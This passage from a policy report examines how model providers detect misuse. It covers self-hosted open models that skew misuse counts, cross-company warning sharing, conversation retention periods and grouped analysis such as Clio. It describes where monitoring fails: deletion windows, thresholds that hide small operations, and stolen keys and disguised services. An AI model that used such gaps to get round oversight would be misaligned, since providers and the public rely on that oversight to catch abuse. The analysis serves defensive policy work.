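A move to self-hosting would distort the counts that model providers publish. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 criminal operations use AI in one year and 1,500 in the next, while the share that use hosted models falls from 80% to 40%. If providers find 20% of the hosted operations in both years, their count falls from 160 to 120 even though the total number of operations rose by half.

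| Invented example | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| All operations | 1,000 | 1,500 |
| On hosted models | 800 | 600 |
| Self-hosted | 200 | 900 |
| Found by providers | 160 | 120 |

Misuse rises by half while the providers' count of it falls by a quarter. The providers have done nothing wrong, and tests would show that their classifiers work as well as before. A newspaper could reasonably but mistakenly report that AI crime was falling. For the providers' count to rise by half too, from 160 to 240, they would have had to double their detection rate to 40%.

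Knowing the detection rate would not solve the problem. A provider that divided its 120 cases by 0.20 would correctly estimate 600 hosted operations but miss the 900 self-hosted ones. The real situation is also more complicated than the example, because some companies that run open models may hardly look for misuse. Operations on their services would leave logs but would be almost as unlikely as self-hosted ones to be counted.

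### Estimating the total from two lists

Biologists have a method for counting animals they can't see all at once. They catch some fish, mark them, release them, and later catch a second group. If a tenth of the second group have marks, the first catch was probably about a tenth of all the fish in the lake. The same method could in principle estimate AI misuse from two lists of cases:

estimated total = first list × second list ÷ cases on both lists

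Suppose there are 600 hosted and 400 self-hosted operations. Providers find 120, all of them hosted. Incident responders, the specialists whom victims call in after an attack, separately recognise AI use in 10% of each kind, which gives them 60 hosted and 40 self-hosted cases. By chance, they should find 10% of the providers' 120 cases, or 12. The estimated total is then 120 × 100 ÷ 12 = 1,000, which is correct even though the providers can't see any self-hosted cases.

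The method works only if responders recognise self-hosted and provider-hosted cases equally well. They may learn that a model was used only when a provider tells them or when they see that the malware contacted a provider. If so, they will miss more of the self-hosted cases, and the estimate will be too low.

| Self-hosted cases that responders recognise | Responders' list | On both lists | Estimated total | True total |
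|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 12 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 2% | 68 | 12 | 680 | 1,000 |
| None | 60 | 12 | 600 | 1,000 |

The estimate equals the hosted operations plus a fraction of the self-hosted ones. That fraction is the responders' recognition rate for self-hosted cases divided by their rate for hosted cases. With 600 hosted operations, 400 self-hosted ones, and recognition rates of 2% for self-hosted cases and 10% for hosted cases, the estimate is 600 + 400 × 0.2 = 680. The providers' detection rate cancels out, so better classifiers would not correct the error.

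Researchers couldn't detect the mistake from the lists either, because the overlap is 12 in every row. They would need to test the responders separately, for example by staging attacks with hosted and self-hosted models and asking the responders which attacks involved AI.

The overlap is also so small that chance could easily make it 8 or 16 instead of 12, which would change the first estimate to 1,500 or 750. Matching the cases is difficult too, because a provider may know an attacker's account while the responder knows only the victim. If the two sides failed to match half of their common cases, the estimate would double to 2,000.

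Such a comparison could still be useful, because even if responders recognised no self-hosted cases, it would suggest that providers had found 120 of 600 hosted operations, or 20%.

### AI-made sexual abuse imagery

Open models have probably changed the production of sexual abuse imagery more than they have changed hacking. Casper and colleagues describe altered open image models as the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. Walton saw hardware as an obstacle for hackers, but it is much less of one for people making this imagery, because many image models are small enough to run on a home computer.

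People often adapt these models with a LoRA, a small add-on file that changes what a model produces. *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (Mai, Heine and colleagues, 2026) explains that someone can train one on consumer hardware from a few pictures and share it separately from the model. The paper cites a study that found 35,000 variants on public model-sharing sites that could generate non-consensual images of particular people.

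Investigators of AI-generated child sexual abuse material depend less on prompts, because the image itself may be illegal and can be found wherever someone shares it. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and works to remove such material, reported that the number of AI-generated videos of child sexual abuse rose by 26,385% between 2024 and 2025, to about 265 times as many. The 2024 number was probably small, and better detection could explain part of the increase, but the foundation could observe the increase without any provider's log.

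The count doesn't cover images that people made and kept to themselves. It also doesn't show which model made a video, since people who share such material rarely disclose this. As generated images become more realistic, analysts may find it harder to tell that AI made them, and police may search for a child who doesn't exist.

Some people use a website instead of running a model themselves. Mai and colleagues cite an estimate that websites that turn ordinary photographs of real people into nude pictures get more than 40 million unique visitors a month. The operators may log every request, but they are selling the abuse, so they have little reason to report it.

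### What could replace a provider's view

Companies that run open models for others could monitor them much as closed providers do. This is probably the most direct substitute, because it would produce the same kind of evidence. It would also have given Hugging Face a chance to notice many unrelated computers requesting nearly identical commands from Qwen. However, it would not cover self-hosted models, and strict checks at one company could push offenders to a less careful one.

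Model-sharing sites can supply other clues, such as download counts, the model from which each altered copy came, and example images that users upload. This information helped researchers find the 35,000 abusive variants, so it can reveal what people want to make, but it is a poor measure of how often they succeed. Casper and colleagues report that gpt-oss-120b has more than three million downloads a month, but one person can download it several times and pass copies to others. Mai and colleagues add that much of the information on these sites is self-reported and easy to falsify, and that it disappears when people move to private forums.

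Some developers ask users to give contact details and agree to a licence before downloading a model. These steps may help police identify a careless suspect later, but they don't control what anyone does with the model. Özcan and colleagues cite Meta's open models, which people allegedly used for Chinese military purposes although the licence prohibited it.

Records of rented computing could help detect misuse of the largest open models. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about 500 gigabytes even when compressed to half a byte per parameter, so most people who want to run it have to rent powerful machines. Tse, Galeev and colleagues therefore expect misuse of the largest open models to be concentrated among well-resourced groups (*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, 2026).

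But a rental company would not normally have the prompts, and its records of someone misusing a model would look much like its records of a business renting the same machines for ordinary work. The records are therefore more useful for checking a suspect than for finding one. They also don't cover smaller models that people can run on their own computers. Compressed in the same way, the Qwen model that APT28 used takes up about 16 gigabytes, which fits on a good gaming computer.

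Marks in a model's output are more promising for images than for hacking. Some developers add a watermark, a subtle signal that shows which model made a picture. Mai and colleagues describe how a watermark found on a seized device could help police tell whether a person made an illegal image or downloaded it. Research is divided on whether fine-tuning removes such marks, and Tse and colleagues argue that users can strip or avoid any labelling system in an open model, so the absence of a mark would prove nothing. Marks also can't help anyone detect an image that never leaves its maker's computer.

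In a staged release, a developer first offers a model only through its own service and may publish the weights later. The developer can study several months of logs before deciding whether to publish them, and defenders have more time to fix flaws that the model can find. But attackers can wait for the weights, and the logs stop being informative once people can download the model. Özcan and colleagues propose deciding how openly to release each model according to its demonstrated safety. They also point out that relying on individual companies is difficult because one developer can release, with minimal testing, the kind of model that another considers too dangerous to release openly.

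Developers can also remove dangerous material from the training data, so the model never learns it. Casper and colleagues cite studies in which this greatly reduced models' knowledge of topics relevant to biological weapons. One method needed less than 1% of the computing power used for training, but it also discarded many harmless documents. Another attempt at filtering, on gpt-oss, was ineffective. Filtering is especially difficult for hacking, because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge.

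Even perfect filtering would not show investigators how a model is used. Filtering is part of a strategy in which developers accept that they won't see misuse and try to limit what the model can do. The EU's voluntary code for general-purpose models takes a similar approach. According to Özcan and colleagues, the code acknowledges that open models are hard to monitor after release and encourages developers to concentrate on earlier safeguards, documentation and warnings to businesses that build on the models.

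### The case for openness

Independence from the developer prevents monitoring, but it also has large benefits. Researchers can study an open model without the developer's permission, and some research on how models work inside requires direct access to the parameters. AISI uses open models for some of its safety research. Outsiders can also check whether a developer has described its model accurately, which they can do only to a limited extent through the company's interface.

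Anyone with enough hardware can measure what an open-weight model such as Z.ai's GLM would do for an attacker, as Epoch AI did in its Firefox experiment. This partly compensates for the concentration of evidence in a few companies. These tests show what misuse is possible, but how much misuse happens is harder to learn, because nobody can review users who run GLM on their own machines.

Privacy is another strong argument for open models. A hospital can run one on its own computers without sending patients' records to an AI company, and a business that has suffered a break-in can use one to examine the stolen files without exposing them again. Users also don't have to worry that a provider will change or withdraw the model. Tse and colleagues also argue that open models reduce the power of a few large firms and help people in poorer countries adapt AI to their own languages. Some of them work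 for Z.ai, which has an interest in making this case, but they are frank about the drawbacks. The framework lists developers' loss of visibility as the first misuse risk of open release.

No one knows how to give this privacy only to people with good intentions. The Malian intelligence service's surveillance platform runs on local models, so outsiders cannot check how it is used, just as they cannot read the hospital's records.

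The decision to release a model also depends on what people can already download. If an equally capable open model exists, keeping the new one closed will not bring any misuse back into a provider's logs, because offenders can use the older one. The objection to release is much stronger when the new model can do something dangerous that no open model can. Until it is released, anyone who wants that ability has to use it through a company that might be monitoring use.

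## Operations spread across several companies, and the sharing of warnings

An operation that uses models hosted by three different companies leaves a log at each one. Even a company that reads its entire log sees only part of the operation, and that part may look harmless.

In October 2025, OpenAI reported that it had disrupted more than 40 networks since February 2024, and that their operators increasingly seemed to use several models. An influence operation, probably Russian, used ChatGPT to write video prompts, apparently for other companies' models, so OpenAI had the prompts but probably not the videos. A group of Chinese-language accounts wrote phishing emails, which trick people into giving away passwords or opening malware, and asked ChatGPT how to automate more of the work with DeepSeek. OpenAI couldn't tell whether the group did so.

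Many requests in such cases are for translations, small code changes or simple websites, which ordinary customers also want. Outside information can make these requests easier to interpret. The Chinese-language accounts behaved like a group that the security companies Proofpoint and Volexity had described publicly, and in at least one case the email address behind a ChatGPT account had reportedly also been used to send phishing messages.

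OpenAI discussed the problem again in February 2026, citing the Chinese campaign against Japan's prime minister, which apparently went ahead using models whose use OpenAI couldn't monitor.

Anthropic found a similar split in Bangladesh, where one person used 29 Claude accounts to invent news in support of the Awami League party. The output included at least 300 false stories and 1,500 prompts for images. Claude couldn't make images, so the prompts probably went to other companies' models. Anthropic found matching videos on Facebook, YouTube and TikTok but couldn't identify all the channels that published the material.

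A company that has records of two stages of an operation can connect them on its own. Google Threat Intelligence Group saw an unidentified group use Gemini to look for particular email addresses and passwords, and soon afterwards saw the group send phishing messages to all of those accounts. If the group had done its research with Claude, Anthropic would have had the list of targets and Google might have had only the phishing messages.

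### Stolen keys and disguised services

Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment, took API keys for AI models during several break-ins. They used one key for about three weeks, according to Anthropic. In that time they broke into a French retail chain, probed an identity platform, continued an attack on a non-profit organisation and worked on a shop for stolen payment cards that posed as a French police website.

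The key's owner could have noticed unusual use or a larger bill, but would not normally have seen the attackers' prompts. The retail chain could find traces of the break-in on its own systems, but had no reason to connect them with another company's Claude account. Anthropic doesn't explain how the three weeks ended. If the owner had told Anthropic that the traffic wasn't theirs, Anthropic would have had enough reason to cancel the key, and would have known to read the requests as coming from a stranger.

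Some underground services also mislead their buyers about where the records are. Xanthorox, a toolkit for writing malware and phishing messages, was advertised as a "bespoke, privacy preserving self-hosted AI", but Google Threat Intelligence Group found that it ran on several commercial AI products, including Gemini. A researcher who had seen only the advertisement would have counted Xanthorox as a self-hosted model with no provider log. Google disabled the accounts and projects it had linked to the service, but didn't name the other providers or mention having warned them.

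Google adds that criminals struggle to build their own models and rely on mature commercial ones. Some misuse that appears to outsiders to run on self-hosted models may therefore have left logs at several companies.

| Operation | What the reporting company could see | What it missed | Who may have had the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese-language phishing group | Draft emails, code, questions about DeepSeek | Whether the automation went ahead | Another model provider; email and security companies |
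| Fake news in Bangladesh | Stories and image prompts | The images; some of the channels | Image-model companies; social media platforms |
| Stolen key | Requests under a customer's name | At first, probably, who was really sending them | The key's owner; the organisations under attack |
| Xanthorox | Accounts that connected the service to Gemini | Requests to other companies' models | Other providers; the seller |

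### What a warning can contain

Companies can fill some of these gaps by warning each other, and they can do so without handing over whole conversations.

| What a company shares | Example | What the receiver can do | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indicators | A server address, web domain or file fingerprint | Search its own records at once | Unrelated people may share an address |
| Account patterns | Several accounts with one payment card and the same working hours | Look for similar groups of accounts | May expose personal data or match innocent users |
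| Descriptions of behaviour | Fake law firms that approach fraud victims | Adjust classifiers and brief investigators | Often too general to identify anyone |
| Conversation content | The prompts and answers | Judge intent and check the sender's interpretation | Exposes private messages, sometimes those of victims |

Indicators are the easiest of these to use. Anthropic traced about 70 fake news websites to a French advertising agency, partly because they all ran behind a single web-hosting set-up with its own identifier. Anthropic published the identifier and a sample of the sites so that other companies could act on them. But an operator can move to a new server in an afternoon, so descriptions of behaviour usually stay useful for longer.

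The best recipient for a warning depends on what the sender wants to happen. Another model provider can search its prompts, a web host can take down a server, and a bank can stop a payment. Google put the indicators from its February 2026 report in a collection that any registered user can open for free. OpenAI and Anthropic often write that they shared indicators with "partners", so outsiders cannot tell who got the warning.

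The speed of warnings matters more than it used to. In one case, a Russian-speaking criminal group found a way to steal keys from an AI company, then tried much the same attack on roughly thirty AI companies in about four days. If the attacks were evenly spaced, a new one began about every three hours. At that pace, a warning six hours after the first attack would have reached all but two of the companies in time, while a warning after 72 hours would have come too late for about three-quarters of them. A 2026 proposal called the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) would give members 72 hours to notify customers of an incident, Cybersecurity Dive reported. That may be fast enough for a careful explanation of the incident, but it is slow for sharing the address of a server used in the attack.

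The receiver should then search its own records, look for evidence beyond the match, decide what to do and tell the sender what it found. The reply is easy to neglect, but without it the sender can't learn whether the warning was right.

### A scam in three harmless pieces

In this invented example, a group takes money for a trading platform that doesn't exist. One member asks company A's chatbot to translate friendly messages from an investment adviser called Helen Marsh. Another uses company B's image model to make portraits of a smiling woman in an office. A third has company C's programming agent build a website where customers can see their balances, and a hidden page where staff can type in those balances.

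Each request has an ordinary explanation, so none of the three companies has a good reason to ban anyone. Real advisers write to foreign clients, small firms use invented portraits in advertisements, and programmers often fill an unfinished website with made-up numbers.

A victim then reports the website to a bank, which passes the site's server address to all three companies. Company C finds the account used to build the site and shares a scrambled version of the payment card number, which the others can compare with their own records.

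| Company | What it had | Accounts that match the server | Accounts that match the card |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Translated messages from an adviser | 4 | 3 |
| B | Portraits of a woman in an office | 0 | 1 |
| C | A website with balances that staff type in | 1 | 1 |

The companies exchange one-line descriptions of what the matching accounts did. Together, these show that an image model generated the adviser's face and that the customers' profits were just numbers someone typed in. Combined with the victim's report, this is strong evidence of fraud, and the companies obtained it without sharing any conversations.

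The fourth account at company A belongs to a freelance translator who was once paid to translate a page of the website. If company A had banned every account that matched the server, one of the four people banned would have been innocent. The card is better evidence here, but it could be stolen, in which case its owner is another victim.

A match is more useful when the shared detail is rare. If the server belonged to a large hosting company that runs thousands of websites on one address, 2,000 of company A's customers might have some connection to it. The three scammers would then make up 0.15% of the matches, and the address alone would be nearly useless for finding them.

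### What existing arrangements have achieved

One of the clearest published results of sharing warnings comes from child protection. In 2023, the Tech Coalition, an industry group, launched Lantern, through which companies share details such as email and web addresses connected with the sexual exploitation of children. During its trial, the file-storage company Mega shared web addresses that Meta used to remove more than 10,000 Facebook and Instagram profiles, pages and accounts. The figure doesn't show how many of the removals were correct. Fraud is harder to handle this way because a polite translation used in a scam isn't illegal in itself, as an abusive image can be.

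The Global Signal Exchange does something similar for scams. Google, the Global Anti-Scam Alliance and the DNS Research Federation launched it in 2024 to pool signals such as the addresses of fraudulent websites. Google began by contributing more than 100,000 web addresses of bad merchants, though that figure doesn't measure how many scams the sharing stopped.

The main arrangement among AI companies for sharing warnings is an agreement that members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, signed in March 2025. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists the companies in the first phase as Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The agreement lets them share information about weaknesses in models, threats to models, and dangerous capabilities such as help with biological weapons. Recipients may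 use this information only for listed safety and security purposes.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reports that members have shared security flaws, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum has also used the agreement to develop guidance on biology and hacking requests that could serve good or bad ends. The update describes the first year as promising and credits the sharing with "concrete safety and security improvements". But it doesn't give the number of warnings shared or any example of a member stopping an operation because another member had warned it. The improvements are plausible, but outsiders can't judge how large they are.

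The agreement also defines threats narrowly, as attempts to gain unauthorised access to frontier models or to manipulate them. The Helen Marsh group did neither, since its members used ordinary accounts and the models worked as intended. The Frontier Model Forum argues that a narrow scope keeps the information useful and brings together the teams that can act on it. That argument is a good one when the threat is biological weapons, but the narrow scope leaves ordinary fraud to other channels.

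The most specific outside account of the Forum's work comes from Ghaffary and Eastland (2026), who reported in April that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were using it to share information about Chinese competitors that extract results from their models. Members can evidently cooperate on account-level abuse when they are the victims.

Other industries have information sharing and analysis centres, or ISACs, which pass warnings between organisations such as hospitals. In July 2025, the White House called for a similar centre for AI, the AI-ISAC. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the plan gave the task to the Department of Homeland Security, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre and the national cyber director's office. The information technology industry's centre, IT-ISAC, responded with *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*, which argues for using the centres that already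 exist.

In February 2026, Nick Andersen of the US cybersecurity agency CISA said the AI-ISAC was the subject of an "ongoing policy dialogue" and had no completion date to give, according to Nextgov/FCW's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). There is no sign that it had opened by early December. *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) reported that CISA was missing from the new task force, and experts warned that this could hamper its work with the operators of essential services.

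The US government has moved faster on software flaws. A June 2026 executive order directed the Treasury to form a clearinghouse that checks flaws and helps distribute fixes, according to A&O Shearman's *Trump administration issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity*. In July, the White House said it would bring AI developers and essential services together to share information on vulnerabilities, according to Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026). These efforts could help a hospital repair its software before an attack, but they aren't designed for model providers to tell each other whom they have banned.

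### Two proposals for wider exchanges

SAFE would include companies outside the Forum. People from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia and Red Hat helped draft the proposal, and the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) opened it for comment in August. Members would report AI security incidents and near misses in confidence, and a neutral body would analyse them and publish lessons. SAFE is modelled on NASA's confidential reporting system for aviation. It is mainly meant for learning from failures of AI systems and their safeguards, so it would be better suited to studying how someone stole a key than to passing on a scammer's card details.

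*How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* makes the proposal that most directly addresses the problem of scattered evidence. It calls on governments to found an "Agentic Cybersecurity Exchange" modelled on the Global Signal Exchange. This public-interest body would collect signals about attacks by AI agents from model providers, cloud platforms and other companies whose services agents use, and look for connections between the signals.

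Such an exchange could have helped with both the stolen key and Xanthorox, where no single company had the whole record. It would do little about self-hosted models, except where agents running on them left traces at a cloud platform or another service. The essay discusses the idea in only a few sentences and leaves open who could join, how long the exchange would keep data and who would correct its mistakes. The proposal is about hacking, so the exchange would also not cover the Helen Marsh scam unless its founders widened its scope.

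### Competition law and liability

Competitors who exchange information about customers could use it to divide up a market or shut out a rival. In 2014, the US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise competition concerns, and the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 contains an antitrust exemption for it. The Forum's limits on permitted uses also help guard against anticompetitive use. Sharing a list of scam servers should carry little antitrust risk, but there is more risk in sharing information that helps three leading developers block a competitor's access, even if the competitor broke their rules.

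The 2015 act also protects companies from some lawsuits when they share technical warnings with each other or with the government. It is due to expire on December 11, 2026 (EconoTimes, *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting*, 2026). Banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to extend the protections to 2035, according to DiMolfetta's *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (2026). Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports that Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible committee, insists that any long-term renewal include a provision on speech.

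When the act expired temporarily in September 2025, some companies said they would keep sharing and others declined to say whether they would, according to FDD (2026). If the act lapsed again, sharing would probably shrink but not stop. CNAS (2026) points out that the Trump administration's approach to AI threats depends heavily on the voluntary cooperation that the act supports.

Renewing the act would still leave a gap for AI companies. It covers cyber threat indicators and defensive measures, and information about an account used to translate a fake adviser's messages may be neither. SAFE offers no formal legal protection, according to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026). Julien Soriano, a security executive at Nvidia, told Axios there had been "very little pushback" and that companies wanted to share. That is encouraging, but supporting a proposal is easier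 than sharing details of an embarrassing incident after lawyers have reviewed them. The Frontier Model Forum also warns that companies will share less if a voluntary warning can trigger a legal duty to notify the government.

### Mistakes that spread

Anthropic reversed about a tenth of the bans that users appealed in the first half of 2026, so some warnings based on bans will be wrong. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one of the Forum's six members wrongly bans 100 people and warns the other five, each of which has 50 of those people as customers. If all five ban those customers because of the warning, they add 250 wrongful bans to the original 100. Someone who wins an appeal at the first company would still have two or three other bans to appeal, perhaps without knowing what caused them.

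Sharing warnings can also make a mistake look confirmed. If company B bans a user because of company A's warning, without investigating for itself, and A later learns of the ban, A may take it as independent evidence.

Companies can prevent much of this by treating a warning as a reason to investigate and requiring their own evidence before a ban. They can also record where each warning came from, give it an expiry date and send a correction when the sender reverses its decision. These rules slow the response, which is a problem when an attacker moves to a new target every three hours. A reasonable compromise would be to block a server or suspend a stolen key immediately and take longer over bans on people.

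### Who is left out

None of the main Chinese developers belongs to the Forum's first group of six, and neither does Hugging Face, through which Russian state hackers sent requests to an open model. An attacker who loses access at a member company can go to an outside company that never got the warning, or to a small developer that may have no one to read it.

Some warnings are risky to share widely. A warning about a Chinese state group could reach that group if a Chinese developer received it, and a collection of working jailbreaks is dangerous if a recipient is careless with it. Sharing the address of a scam website is much less risky, so an exchange could send indicators like that to any company that agrees to basic rules and share sensitive material with a smaller group. The Frontier Model Forum plans a trial with companies outside its membership, starting with other frontier developers,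 so the larger outsiders would benefit first.

Even if many more organizations shared warnings, the public might know no more than before, because the warnings would still be confidential. Investigations often require confidentiality, but the Forum could still publish how many warnings its members sent, how quickly they sent them, how many led to action and how many were wrong.

Companies can also warn others by publishing their findings. In 2025, Anthropic exposed an influence operation in a public report, and OpenAI used the details to link it to an actor, known as "A2Z", that it had disrupted the year before. Small developers, foreign companies and journalists could also have used the report to search for the actor.

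## Privacy and the monitoring of conversations

A company can warn others about an account only if its software or staff have examined the account's activity, and the same software also examines everyone else's messages. People ask chatbots about their symptoms, debts and marriages. OpenAI's chief executive wrote in *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy* (Altman, 2025) that an AI account may be one of the most personally sensitive accounts a person ever has.

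Arguments about monitoring often conflate four intrusions of very different severity. A classifier can scan a message about a divorce and discard it within seconds. If the company stores the message for a month, a thief or a court might later obtain it. An employee who reads it learns something about a particular person. If the company discloses it to the police, officers may go to that person's home.

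A company can scan, store, read or disclose conversations without doing all four. Under zero data retention, it scans messages without storing them. OpenAI has an arrangement, formerly called "Eyes Off", in which it stores a customer's content in encrypted logs but lets no employee read them unless the law requires it. A court can make a company hand over conversations that none of its staff have opened.

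### What OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep

The scanning of conversations varies little across OpenAI's and Anthropic's products, but storage and reading vary much more. The table draws on OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* and developer documentation, and on Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* and *How long do you store my organization's data?*. Google's entries reflect its terms in late 2025, which may have changed since.

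| Product | How long the company keeps ordinary conversations | Flagged conversations | Who may read them |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days; temporary chats up to 30 days | Longer for legal or security reasons, with no fixed limit | Reviewers, mainly after a flag |
| OpenAI API | Up to 30 days in abuse-monitoring logs | Longer if needed to protect OpenAI or others from harm | Reviewers, mainly after a flag |
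| OpenAI API, zero data retention | Not at all | Only images that may show child sexual abuse | Reviewers, for those images |
| Claude Free, Pro, Max | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days; up to 5 years in de-identified form if the user allows training | Up to 2 years; classifier scores up to 7 years | Reviewers, mainly after a flag |
| Claude API | Up to 30 days | The same | Reviewers, mainly after a flag |
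| Claude API, zero data retention | Not at all | Up to 2 years | Reviewers, if Anthropic keeps a flagged session |
| Gemini app | 18 months by default; up to 72 hours with history switched off | Up to 3 years for any chat a reviewer has seen | Reviewers, including contractors, who also see ordinary chats |
| Gemini API, paid | 55 days | No separate period | Authorised staff, after a flag |

Disclosure depends less on the product, since all three companies answer valid legal demands and US law requires them to report apparent child sexual abuse material. But a company can't disclose text it never stored, so zero retention protects a customer from later demands to the provider, while a ChatGPT subscriber lacks that protection. Consumers can't buy it. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* points out that zero retention never applied to the Free,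 Plus, Go or Pro plans.

Zero-retention agreements have exceptions. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, the company may still keep a flagged session for up to two years. OpenAI may suspend the arrangement for particular customers and models when it needs to investigate severe risks, after notifying the customer in writing. Its staff may then read what the classifiers flag. The notice does no harm if the customer is an honest business with one bad user, but a customer who is the offender can take it as a warning to stop or move elsewhere.

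In June 2026, Anthropic ended zero retention for its most capable models, which it calls Covered Models. *Data retention practices for Covered Models* sets a 30-day retention period on every platform that offers these models. By default, no employee can read the stored text. A small group of approved reviewers can open a conversation for reasons such as a flag, and a log that they can't alter records each access.

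Anthropic expected customers to dislike the rule. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) quotes a risk report in which the company warned of "real risks to our business success", especially if competitors didn't follow. OpenAI didn't follow, and on August 19 it presented Private Safety Processing as a way to keep zero retention for its strongest models. Anthropic then announced its own scheme with customer-held storage, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, and gave eligible customers temporary zero retention until the scheme was ready. A company that requires more data storage than its rivals can evidently lose business over it, which limits how much any one provider will require on its own.

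The two schemes differ most when the customer is the offender. OpenAI can act on an alert and cut the customer off without seeing any text. Anthropic's software analyses a rolling window of traffic for signs of stolen credentials or offensive cyber or biological work, but leaves the customer's own staff to review the flags. That suits a bank with a rogue employee, but it would have been a poor way to catch the platform that used zero retention to hide its life scientists' requests, because the platform's own staff would have received the flags. Anthropic still applies its real-time classifiers and enforcement systems to all traffic, so it wouldn't depend entirely on the customer's honesty.

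Providers also keep safety logs for less time than records that customers want for themselves. Organisations can use Anthropic's compliance tool to retrieve transcripts of their employees' local Claude Code sessions, which are kept for six years by default. An investigator who starts late may therefore learn more from an attacker's employer than from the provider's safety logs.

### What 30-day deletion does to an investigation

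Suppose an attacker uses a hosted model every day for 130 days. If the provider deletes conversations after 30 days and notices the attacker on the last day, it has the conversations from days 101 to 130 but has lost those from the first 100 days, or 77% of the operation. The 130-day length is only an example. It is sometimes quoted for the Russian espionage group GTG-20006, but Anthropic's case study of the group gives no duration.

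The missing part would probably include the choice of targets and the first break-ins. The provider could tell current victims what the attacker was doing to them, but an organisation robbed in the second month might never find out.

An early flag makes a large difference if it leads the provider to freeze the whole account. With a 30-day window, a freeze on day 40 saves everything from day 11 onwards. The number of days lost is the day of the freeze minus the length of the window, or zero if that is negative.

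| What the provider does in the example | Days that survive | Days lost |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps nothing | None | 130 |
| Deletes after 30 days, freezes the account on day 130 | 101 to 130 | 100 |
| Deletes after 55 days, freezes the account on day 130 | 76 to 130 | 75 |
| Deletes after 30 days, freezes the account on day 40 | 11 to 130 | 10 |
| Deletes after 30 days, freezes the account on day 30 or earlier | All | 0 |
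| Deletes after 30 days but keeps flagged days, one in ten | 10 of the first 100, and 101 to 130 | 90 |

The last row matters because Anthropic's two-year period applies only to a flagged "chat or session", not to everything the user wrote. Flagged sessions are likely to be the most alarming ones, so they help to justify a ban, but the harmless-looking sessions between them may contain the next target's name or an accomplice's email address. Anthropic keeps classifier scores for seven years, and these could show when the misuse began but not what the user asked for.

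Investigators can also lose evidence by delaying after the discovery. Anthropic spent ten days working out which accounts belonged together in the Chinese espionage campaign of 2025. If a provider freezes the accounts' records only at the end of such an investigation, another ten days of records will have expired. A sensible provider would freeze the records before investigating.

A consumer account may preserve more records than a business one. If an offender uses a consumer Claude or ChatGPT subscription for 130 days and never deletes a chat, the full history remains, but if they delete each chat immediately, at most the last 30 days remain.

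Keeping everything for 130 days would be the simplest remedy, but the provider would then hold more than four times as much text, nearly all of it from harmless people. A break-in would expose four months of their conversations instead of one. Freezing the logs of flagged accounts would reduce privacy far less. The hypothetical classifier discussed earlier, which wrongly flagged 1% of harmless users, would lead to freezes on about 10,000 of a million accounts. Most of those users would be innocent, so a freeze should end when a reviewer clears the account.

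### Looking at groups instead of people

A provider can learn a lot about how people use its models without anyone reading individual conversations. Anthropic's best-known system for this is Clio, which Tamkin and colleagues described in *Clio* (2024). It works in several steps:

1. A Claude model writes a short summary of each conversation and leaves out names and other identifying details.
2. Software converts each summary into a list of numbers, so that summaries with similar meanings get similar numbers, and sorts them into groups.
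3. A model writes a title and description for each group, again without private details.
4. The system drops any group that contains too few accounts or conversations.
5. A model checks the remaining descriptions for private information and removes those that fail.

Analysts then browse a map of topics. Tamkin and colleagues tried the method on a million Claude conversations. They also used it to find a network of accounts that wrote spam for search engines with similar prompts. Each request looked ordinary by itself, so a single-message classifier would probably have missed the misuse that grouping revealed.

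The step that drops small groups protects both people with unusual lives and small criminal operations. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a provider shows a theme only when at least 1,000 accounts share it. Five people who run a fake investment firm, with one account each, would not appear as a group of their own, because it would take 200 such gangs doing much the same thing to reach the threshold. The system would more likely put the five into a large group such as "translating business letters". If that group has 40,000 accounts, the gang makes up 0.0125% of it, and the group's description would not mention them.

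Lowering the threshold to five accounts would make the gang visible, but it would also make visible five members of a support group for a rare disease, or five colleagues planning to report their employer. It could also produce too many groups to review. If a million accounts each belong to one group, a threshold of 1,000 allows at most 1,000 groups, while a threshold of five allows 200,000. The Bangladeshi propagandist who ran 29 Claude accounts would have been invisible with a threshold of 1,000 and very hard to find with a threshold of five.

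Later work has gone in two directions. The hierarchical summaries of Sumers and colleagues keep the link to an account, which helps to find small operations at the cost of the anonymity that Clio offers. Google researchers went the other way in *Urania* (2025), which adds differential privacy to a system similar to Clio. Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can affect a published result. In its simplest form, for any possible result,

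probability with the person's data ≤ e^ε × probability without it

and the same holds with the two sides exchanged. The number ε (epsilon) sets how strict the limit is. At a strict setting of 0.1, one account can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most 1.11. For five accounts together, the limit is e^0.5, or about 1.65. The published map of topics would therefore look nearly the same whether or not the gang existed.

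This limitation is built into the guarantee, so better software can't remove it. Grouped analysis is a good way to notice a new kind of scam used by thousands of people and to decide which classifier to build next, but it can't replace methods that look at individual accounts.

### AI services on sealed hardware

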